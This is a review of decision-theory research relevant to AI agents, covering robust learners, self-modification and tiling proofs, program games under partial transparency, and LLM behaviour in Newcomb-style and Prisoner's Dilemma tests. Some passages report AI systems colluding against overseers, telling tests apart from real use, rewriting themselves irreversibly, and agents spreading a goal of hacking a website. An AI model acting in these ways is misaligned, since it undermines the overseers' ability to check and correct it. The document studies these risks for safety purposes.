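Appel and Kosoy's learner weighs reward against information. Its planned actions should earn a good reward under every hypothesis that they would not distinguish from its current estimate. The estimates come from an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, much as a logical inductor does. For an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over T episodes grows at most in proportion to H·√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T. With 100 times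 as many episodes, the new bound rises about tenfold and the old one more than twentyfold.

Appel and Kosoy left open how much computation this takes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents a case where a learner can be fast in both senses. The learner's options are points in one ball, the outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis constrains an option's average outcome with a set of linear equations.

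The simpler algorithm keeps an ellipsoid representing the average outcomes it treats as possible. It picks the option whose worst case within the ellipsoid is best, plays it for n rounds, and averages the results. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid. This happens only about log n times and adds up to n to the regret each time. Over T rounds there are about T/n other blocks, and random noise adds about √n to the regret in each. The total regret is roughly n·log n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3).

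A refined version tracks the running average and ends a block as soon as the evidence against its current beliefs is strong enough. This lowers the regret to about √T, which no learner can beat by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved most of the T^(2/3) result themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T when they gave it their notes.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle) is enough, and so is replacing the ball of options with a general polytope. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't quickly find the best option. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best option is easy but learning is still hard.

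### Infra-Bayesian agents in experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing states. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, and it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

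In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched between the two choices at this threshold and earned the most possible at every accuracy tested. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. EDT also recommends taking one box here, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two rules.

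A second experiment involved learning. The two arms of a slot machine gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent didn't know which was which. The world could be "safe" or "risky", and in a risky world the better arm sometimes also carried a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but only Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that started with either a 99% or a 1% probability of a risky world. The "greedy" agents always took the arm with the highest expected reward, and the others used Thompson sampling.

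| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
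| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only over an agent with a prior that wrongly makes risky worlds very unlikely. Pulling the better arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 on average in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better avoids it whenever its probability of risk is above 4%. Even a prior of 50% would have made the agent careful, though the true share of risky worlds is 99%.

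In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so in the median run the agent chose that arm in about 99 of 100 rounds.

### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

Another of Aryal and colleagues' tests illustrates the objection. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it at least a 0.4 chance of reward. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had rewarded more often for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an adversary could be using the first arm as bait, but most environments contain no such adversary.

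Taken to the extreme, an agent that allows for any disaster might do nothing else but prepare for one. In a discussion of the theory, a reader brought up a meteor that might come through the ceiling at any moment. Appel replied that it depends on where the Knightian uncertainty sits. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to an ordinary world and 5% to a world where anything can happen. If v(a) is the value of action a in the ordinary world, its score is

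0.95·v(a) + 0.05 × (worst case if anything can happen)

In the second world, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so that world's term is the same for every action and doesn't affect its choice. The agent behaves as usual, apart from taking precautions that barely interfere with its other goals. But if it has no probabilities for the two worlds, the meteor is always the worst case, and the reader's complaint is justified.

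Another reader asked why the agent should assume the worst, since assuming the best and making wrong predictions infinitely bad gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy answered that only assuming the worst yields a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn that class of hypotheses, it will in the long run get at least the value guaranteed under that hypothesis.

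Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the guarantee then holds for the most favourable of them, as Appel and Kosoy point out. Suppose the agent considers both "the second arm pays at least 0.4 on average" and "the first arm pays 0.7 on average". If both are true, a learner with low regret must earn close to 0.7 per round. The agent that never left the second arm considered only the vaguer kind of hypothesis. On this view, a learner with enough precise hypotheses is no more cautious in the long run than its environment requires.

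This reply works less well when mistakes can do great harm. The regret bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaling the slot machine with the trap to fit shrinks the range from −1,000 to 1 down to a width of 1, and the gap between the arms from 0.4 to about 0.0004. A regret of √T is 1/√T per round, which falls below 0.0004 only after about six million rounds, even if we ignore the constants in the bound. Until then, the theorem allows the learner to pull the worse arm every time, and it allows a catastrophe every few thousand rounds.

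## Proving that an agent will keep its own decision rule

The regret bounds for robust learners, like the theorems about FairBot and Newcomb's problem, describe a program that doesn't change. If an agent can edit its own code or build other agents to act for it, a proof that it cooperates today holds only until the first edit. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that already rewrite their own codebases. Such systems usually favour the versions with the highest benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better coder will also make better edits. The paper found that an agent's score and its potential for further improvement don't match well. Neither quantity measures whether later versions will choose by the same rule.

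*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines what it means for an agent to keep its decision rule. The paper divides an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A decision rule tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, so that the rule repeats over time like a tile across a floor. CDT does not tile, because a CDT agent that is about to be copied wants to rewrite itself so that both copies will cooperate.

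The definition of trust also applies between different agents. A person deciding whether to trust an AI system faces a version of the alignment problem. An AI system that trusts its operators in this sense has no incentive to manipulate them or stop them from shutting it down.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose agent A runs a simulated chemical plant, so that every fact about the plant is a fact of arithmetic. A may open a valve only if PA proves that the valve is safe to open. It may also hand the plant over to B, a program with the same rule and a faster processor, but only if PA proves that B will open nothing but safe valves. A can't work out in advance which valves B will open without doing all of B's work, so it has to reason from B's code:

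1. If B opens valve v, then PA proves "v is safe", because B never opens a valve without a proof.
2. So if B opens valve v, then v is safe.

PA can prove line 1. Proving line 2 also requires the statement "if PA proves that v is safe, then v is safe", and by Löb's theorem PA can prove that statement only for valves it can already prove safe.

Suppose valve 7 is dangerous and PA can prove that it is. To be sure that B won't open it, A would have to prove that PA does not also prove valve 7 safe. That would amount to proving PA's consistency within PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, keeps A from handing control of the plant to B, even though B follows the same rule and is better at applying it.

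An agent could avoid the problem by predicting each of B's moves, but it can't do this for a successor much smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the agent to base its trust on general facts about the successor, a condition they called the Vingean principle. In a report MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

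One partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If a finite calculation settles whether a valve is safe, then PA+1 proves line 2 for a successor that uses PA. An agent that starts with PA+100 can approve a successor with PA+99, which can approve one with PA+98, and so on. But each generation can prove less than the last, and the sequence ends after a hundred successors.

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows that a proof system can prove something false if it trusts itself without limit. An agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button, and each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version. It knows that the next version will act only after proving that someone will press the button. If it trusts that proof, it can leave the button alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each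 version proved that someone would.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) relaxes the requirement so that the agent proves that safety proofs will exist for its successor's actions, rather than that the actions will be safe. In the plant, this is line 1. Anyone who believes that PA is sound can then conclude that B is safe, even though A can't. Payor notes that the idea is more than a decade old and expects the solution to be brittle. One difficulty arises in the plant if B may build a successor C under the same relaxed rule. A can then prove only that PA proves that a safety proof exists for each valve C opens, and every further generation adds another "PA proves".

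Another option is to keep the system's proof checker fixed, so that no agent has to approve its replacement. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every modification a program makes to itself should carry a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though it rewrites itself. But a system with a fixed checker can't move to a better logic.

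### Trust without proof

An agent that maximises expected utility does not need a proof of line 2, as long as it expects at least as much utility from leaving its successor alone as from modifying it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent can consider its successor's estimates reliable without running into the obstacle. He did not show that such agents tile, but Demski and colleagues prove this, in what they call mathematical sketches, for two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009.

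Both versions calculate expected utility from the agent's prior beliefs:

- **UDT 1.1** picks the whole policy π with the highest E[u | my policy is π].
- **UDT 1.0** responds to each observation o with the action a that has the highest E[u | my policy responds to o with a].

In this setting, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. For each such action, there is another that looks the same but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that could solder its own circuits could also pretend to.

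The proof for UDT 1.1 converts any policy that includes self-modification into one without it, by replacing each self-modifying action with its look-alike and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. Both policies produce the same outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on this behaviour. The two policies are then equally good, so self-modification is never strictly better. The proof needs some assumption of this kind, because an environment could punish agents for keeping their rule.

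Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one enormous calculation, so it leaves no decisions to later versions of itself and never needs to trust them. A realistic agent, however, has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation.

UDT 1.0 leaves room for this, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice. It forgets its first choice but knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that it presses red on the other try with probability r, and treats the two choices as independent, then red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r). When r is above 2/3, it presses red. Such an agent would gladly press green and rewire itself to press green on the other try as well, since that guarantees $10.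 (If it couldn't tell the two tries apart, a single response would cover both and it would press green.)

Demski and colleagues first avoid this problem by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good to the agent. UDT 1.0 then tiles, but only because they have assumed that the agent thinks well of its own decisions.

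### How the main proof works

Their main theorem gives the agent reasons for trusting itself. It restricts self-modification severely. Each self-modifying action m, taken in response to o, forces exactly one response f to one other observation o′, and f can't itself be a self-modification. Let m̂ be the look-alike of m, and let V(x, y) be the expected utility if the agent responds to o with x and to o′ with y. The proof compares m with the best action that leaves the agent unchanged:

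1. Taking m is worth V(m̂, f). This is a finer version of the fairness assumption: forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway.
2. V(m̂, f) is at most V(a, b), where a and b are the best pair of responses in which a is not a self-modification.
3. The agent expects at least V(a, b) if it chooses well at o and does "its part in the best pair" at o′, whatever that turns out to be. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
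4. The agent is certain that its part in the best pair is also the response that UDT 1.0 would pick at o′ by itself. This excludes traps like the red button.
5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 at o′, so supposing that it does adds no information. What remains is the expected utility of the best action at o that is not a self-modification.

So m is never strictly better. This result is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent only has to know which rule it will use at o′, not what it will do there.

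The certainty in line 5 matters because any doubt about its own later conduct can give the agent a motive to modify itself. In the button game, suppose the agent means to press green but assigns a 10% chance to pressing red on the other try. Pressing green is then worth $9, while pressing green and forcing green on the other try is worth $10.

Demski and colleagues consider line 3 one of the proof's main weaknesses because it requires the agent to estimate the value of its later move as well as if it knew the move, even if it doesn't. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Lines 3 and 4 also require the agent to have accurate beliefs about its own expectations, and the known framework for such beliefs can't be run on a computer.

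A follow-up note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens line 3. If the agent's expectation there falls short by ε, and the other lines hold exactly, a self-modifying action can look better by at most ε. The note then argues that the average error of a learner based on the auction agents of Oesterheld and colleagues shrinks to zero over many rounds. One version of the argument also assumes that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other. Another version instead requires the agent to try every combination of responses infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The agent can do this without modifying itself, by trying the look-alikes.

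The guarantee applies to an average, so it still allows occasional rounds in which the agent clearly prefers to rewrite itself. An occasional lapse hardly matters if the mistake is ordinary, but one such round is enough for the agent to rewrite itself irreversibly.

### Why agents that update would rewrite themselves

These theorems concern updateless agents because agents that update often want to constrain their later selves' choices. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows EDT assigns an expected value of $4,950 to the policy of paying, just as an updateless agent does. But it knows that it will refuse to pay once it sees tails, so it would give up almost $4,950 to have its later self modified to pay.

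Demski rejects the compromise that EDT is right about which act is best now and UDT is right about which policy is best. He thinks decisions belong to a single agent because they share a purpose, much as an animal's heart and teeth both serve the animal. Good advice to that agent should not set one of its decisions against another.

He also thinks a decision problem should include an account of how an agent could come to face it with accurate beliefs. One can then put different decision rules into the problem and compare their average results. By this standard, UDT is optimal in every problem whose probabilities it has been given.

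Demski grants that the last condition is a drawback. EDT needs only the agent's current probabilities and utilities, and CDT needs causal information as well, but UDT also needs a prior. No single prior makes UDT optimal in every problem, and nobody has settled what a real agent's prior should be, or which mathematical truths that prior should already contain.

Demski grants two further doubts. First, his standard allows a predictor to ask what the agent would do on seeing something that never happens. A stricter standard would require even an imagined agent to know that it might be imaginary, and agents that update would then have the information they need to choose well. He leans towards the looser standard because it seems more general, but could imagine the two turning out to be equivalent. Second, an agent might care only about the world it is actually in, and treat the result of the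 coin toss as part of what it cares about. Such an agent may reasonably refuse to pay.

### Stability under precommitment

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formal test of whether a decision rule gives an agent reason to bind itself. The test uses a precommitment game, which is a decision problem with extra options for committing to a policy in advance. An agent that takes one of these options makes no further decisions. A rule is precommitment-stable in the game if at least one of the policies it ranks best uses none of the commitment options. Unlike her earlier comparisons with FDT, this test measures each rule only against its own preferences.

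She proved that EDT is stable whenever any two policies give the same probability to every outcome consistent with both. The termite blackmail violates this condition. Having termites but getting no letter is consistent with both paying and refusing, since an owner who gets no letter never acts on either policy. Yet this outcome has a probability of 1% if the owner would pay and 0 if the owner would refuse. With the earlier figures, an owner who will pay expects to lose $990 more than one who has committed to refusing, so an EDT agent would spend up to $990 in advance to stop itself from paying.

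For CDT, Kosoy withdrew her first definition as problematic and proved the narrower result that CDT is stable if the precommitment directly affects only the later decisions it fixes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can also respond to the precommitment, and the only policy CDT ranks best is to commit to taking one box.

Her own rule, Disambiguative Decision Theory, does better on this test. She proved that its idealised version is stable in every pseudocausal game, meaning one where choices in situations of probability zero can't matter. The termite blackmail is one such game. The ordinary version is stable in every game covered by her results for EDT and CDT, all of which become pseudocausal when translated into her format. She expects a similar result for the ordinary version in other pseudocausal games if they are repeated, but has not written it out. Results for the ordinary version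 matter because she thinks the idealised version is incompatible with learning. Neither result covers Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who is never wrong, since that problem is not pseudocausal.

### A bad rule can also endorse itself

Stability doesn't show that a rule is good. The theorem for UDT 1.1 holds for any utility function and any prior, as long as the environment is fair, so it applies to an agent that wants to blow up the chemical plant and to one that is certain valve 7 is harmless. A program that ignores every chance to modify itself is also stable, however it makes its other choices.

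The stable rule an agent ends up with can also depend on the rule it started with. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday. It gains by becoming an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor examines it after the rewrite. But the rewrite can't affect predictions already made, so by CDT's standards the agent should still take both boxes if the predictor examined it on Sunday. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself again, even though it usually wins only $1,000 when the predictor examined it on Sunday and $1,000,000 when the same examination happens after the rewrite.

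Demski and colleagues treat stability as a condition of rationality because a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. Instability therefore counts against a decision rule, but stability is only weak evidence for it. A proof of stability is useful for safety only if there is already reason to want the agent, because the proof then rules out one way the agent could lose its good properties.

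A stable updateless agent also continues to base its choices on its prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* concedes that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". Demski and colleagues answer part of this complaint with an example about a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, a predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid after heads.

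If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after these particular practice tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them as evidence. It pays only when the probability of heads is below 10/11, so it refuses after ten practice heads in a row, which raise that probability to 11/12. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays even after a thousand heads. The agent therefore behaves as if it had updated on the tosses, except where the predictor's reasoning makes updating costly.

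This works because the prior describes the coin correctly. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics starts with much worse beliefs. If it is a logical inductor, a policy based on its early prices would be nearly arbitrary. It is also unclear what such an agent observes, since its beliefs change when it thinks for longer. Treating its full list of prices as the observation is a problem because a sentence that states the whole list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor has not yet priced it. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to deal with this. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that UDT 1.0 can be adapted to such agents.

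Open-minded updatelessness is a compromise that lets the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it sees. This could help an agent that starts with a poor prior, but it makes tiling harder to prove. In the proofs above, every decision maximises the same expectation. Once the probabilities can change, an earlier version of the agent has to judge whether the change was an improvement, using only the prior that the change was meant to correct.

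## How far the theorems reach trained AI systems

The proofs that an agent will keep its decision rule and the proofs that two programs will cooperate both start from a rule that somebody has written down. A trained AI system has no such rule. A large language model is a program, because its weights and the code that runs them determine a probability for every possible output, but the weights contain no explicit instruction such as "cooperate if you find a proof". FairBot's cooperation with its copy follows from one sentence that PA can prove from the code, and nobody knows how to extract a comparable sentence from a language model's billions of weights.

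Levine calls such systems illegible. Even their engineers often can't follow how a model reaches its output except by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything.

### What one would have to specify

A language model returns text rather than the C or D that DupocBot returns, so somebody has to decide which texts count as cooperating. The model may also decline to choose. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, reports that Qwen3-Max refused to give its personal answer to Newcomb's problem when asked for it a second time.

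Goals and beliefs are harder to pin down. Levine calls for definitions precise enough to measure both in an AI system. Levine's example is a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a friendly goal, it may set the pizza down on a motorway if its map is wrong. A model's goal may not be in its weights. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after getting it from another AI agent.

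Functional decision theory (FDT) also requires knowing which other systems run the same procedure. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that two agents built on language models are exact copies only if they share the same model, numerical precision of the weights, surrounding software and prompt. Even exact copies can make different moves, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

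Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability p, using separate random numbers. With the payoffs used so far, each expects

2p² − p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p) = 2p

so the best policy is to cooperate every time. But once p is fixed, one copy's draw carries no information about the other's, and defecting gains 1. The right move therefore depends on whether "the decision" means the probability or the draw. Nothing in the network marks either of them as the decision.

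### Programs that receive a belief instead of code

DupocBot reads its opponent's full code. AI systems usually know much less about each other, perhaps only that they belong to the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a transparency map, which assigns to each program a probability distribution over all the programs in the game. A player's program receives the distribution assigned to its opponent's program as its belief about the opponent. If the map always puts all the probability on the true program, the game is an ordinary program game. If it assigns the same distribution to every program, the players learn nothing about each other, and the game is the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

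Each program has a caution level α for handling uncertainty about its opponent. It works out what it would do against each possible opponent, and cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. Suppose DupocBot assigns 70% probability to CooperateBot and 30% to DefectBot. It cooperates if α = 0.5 and defects if α = 0.8. If it cooperates and the opponent is DefectBot, it loses 1, so this version of DupocBot can be exploited, unlike the original.

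How much must players know about each other before cooperation becomes possible? Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which it never does. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses a program at random, have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument is short:

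1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and player 1's opponent cooperates.
2. There is a program that looks the same to the opponent as player 1's and defects on the belief that player 1's program receives.
3. If player 1 submits it instead, the opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Player 1 now gets 3. If its original program cooperated, it got only 2, so the programs were not in equilibrium.

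The same argument rules out an equilibrium in which only one player cooperates, because the cooperator could gain 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only possible equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues analyse black-box testing, where the opponent knows only how a program behaved on a set of test inputs. The program can behave well on all of those inputs and behave in any way at all on others. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if the program can't tell the real interaction from a test, and some AI models can recognise when someone is testing them.

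Duclaux and colleagues studied cases between the extremes using the eight programs from their earlier analysis of equilibria. They made each program's identity uncertain in two ways, by letting it be confused with programs that make similar moves or with programs that have similar code. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. A transparency of 0.48 therefore means that the belief removes 48% of that uncertainty, not that there is a 48% chance of identifying the opponent.

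With caution 0.8 and blurring by behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for blurring by behaviour and 0.07 for blurring by code. With caution 1, programs cooperated only under full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

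These figures assume that certain proofs don't fit within DupocBot's length limit. If they do fit, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. The figures also depend on the eight programs, so they do not predict how much two language models would need to know about each other.

Duclaux and colleagues don't consider this cooperation desirable, because they are interested in safety methods in which one AI system checks or argues against another. If each system gains by reporting the other but both do better when neither reports, mutual cooperation is collusion against the people in charge. A designer might then want to keep transparency below the threshold.

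### A single number for similarity

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors proposed a simpler form of partial transparency. Each player submits a policy, which receives a number measuring how different the two policies are and turns it into a probability of cooperating. If both players submit "cooperate if the difference is 0, and otherwise defect", they cooperate. A player who switches to a policy that always defects raises the number above 0, so the other player's policy defects too. This depends on the number being trustworthy, because cooperation would collapse if a defecting policy could register a difference of 0. Kundu and colleagues note that the 2023 work assumes a credible signal and leaves open how to construct one.

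Kundu and colleagues studied how language models respond to such a number. Their formal model assumes that if a player changes its strategy, a similar opponent makes the same change with probability b and otherwise does not change. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who defects expects 3(1 − b) instead of 2. Starting from mutual defection, a player who cooperates expects 3b − 1 instead of 0. So when b is above 1/3, cooperation is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. This is the same threshold as for the predictive agents of Meulemans and colleagues. With the payoffs Kundu and colleagues used, the threshold is 1/2.

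They then told nine models that their similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the results varied:

| Models | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating, reached between 60% and 80% |
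| GPT 5.4 mini | defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less, down to never |
| GPT-4o | chose much at random, with a slow rise in cooperation |

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the variation. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. Other models read the score as the probability that the other player makes the same move. Most of these assumed that a player who doesn't match them defects, but a few assumed that it does the opposite of what they do. With the payoffs used in the earlier examples, cooperating is better when the score is above 1/3 under the first assumption and above 2/3 under the second, so a score of 50% can justify either move.

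Some findings suggest that the models apply something like a rule. Their choices changed with the payoffs roughly as the formal model predicts, and the fit was closer when the models reasoned for longer. Other findings are harder to explain by any rule. Some models cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues described the score as a measure of difference. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation was also rare in a game with more than two players, although the formal model's threshold for that game is also 1/2.

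In one test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources ranged from tests of moral reasoning to sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls, which give no evidence of how anyone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random sequences as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

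Models also overestimated how alike they were when they judged similarity themselves, and they cooperated more as a result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard knowledge test, the models' answers differed so much that they realised only about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation when similarity was scored by agreement. When each model instead rated the others after reading their answers and explanations, they realised about 62%.

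### Do language models have a decision rule?

Newcomb's problem is famous, so a model tested on it may have learned the answer from its training text. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all took one box. All the models that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, although Kimi K2.5 gave its answer with little confidence. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking.

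The author then replaced the million dollars with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001 + $1,000 ≈ $1,010. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes unless the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Claude still took one box, reasoning that a reliable predictor would leave it with $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is consistent if the predictor is almost perfect. Grok 4 calculated the same expected values as DeepSeek but still took one box.

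The author considers the models that didn't switch more principled. But by the arithmetic of EDT and FDT, DeepSeek was right to switch, and Grok seems to have learned its answer separately from the reasons for it. The author asked each question only a few times, so these results are closer to anecdotes than measurements.

Researchers at Redwood Research built a larger test, DTBench, which measures whether a model understands a theory separately from whether it agrees with it. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its 537 handcrafted questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found, when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favour EDT.

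A model that agrees with a theory in a questionnaire may not act on it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, with neutral labels such as "Option J" in place of "cooperate". In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, some models always defected, some cooperated to the end, and the rest cooperated until the last round and then defected. A shared style of answering philosophical questions would not have predicted these differences.

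### Training can change the answer

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which training changed both a model's moves and its stated decision theory. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, played against a copy of itself. A player who cooperated lost 1 point, and the other player gained 2 points. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses and scored each by its average result against the other 15.

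Suppose 8 of the 16 responses cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and scores (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 ≈ −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 ≈ 1.07. Training reinforces responses that score above the group's average, so it favours defection. Yet each response would score 1 if all of them cooperated and 0 if all of them defected. Training misses this because it rewards individual responses and never compares whole policies. Bell and colleagues' learners failed in the same way in Newcomb's problem.

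After Kimi learned to defect, its answers to general questions about decision theory also shifted toward CDT. When the researchers asked which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. By comparison, the newest models they asked, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred FDT in 100 of 100 samples.

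Kimi's new view depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour cooperating with a copy, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, it answered "yes" in 0 of 20 samples both before and after training. An agent with a stable rule would answer both questions consistently.

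The researchers chose this set-up to make the effect easy to produce, and they think developers are very unlikely to train released models in environments that mirror this dilemma so directly. Further training might also easily reverse the effect. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that any measured attitude is a fixed property of a model. On the evidence so far, language models seem to have learned several ways of reasoning about these problems, and the prompt and recent training affect which one they use.

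### Programs that language models write

A model can also write a program to play for it. Theorems about program games then apply to the submitted program, whatever produced it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can read and write such programs.

The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a Python library. A model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they replaced nearly all names with random strings. The models can evidently follow the logic of the code instead of just recognising the name of a famous strategy, though they did worse on strategies that use randomness.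 But a prediction that is wrong for about one program in eight does not protect an agent as DupocBot's proofs do.

In the writing test, two agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, studied each other's code and results, and rewrote their programs, for ten versions in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The first versions mostly examined the opponent's code. Later versions were simpler and relied on the history of play, often as variants of tit for tat.

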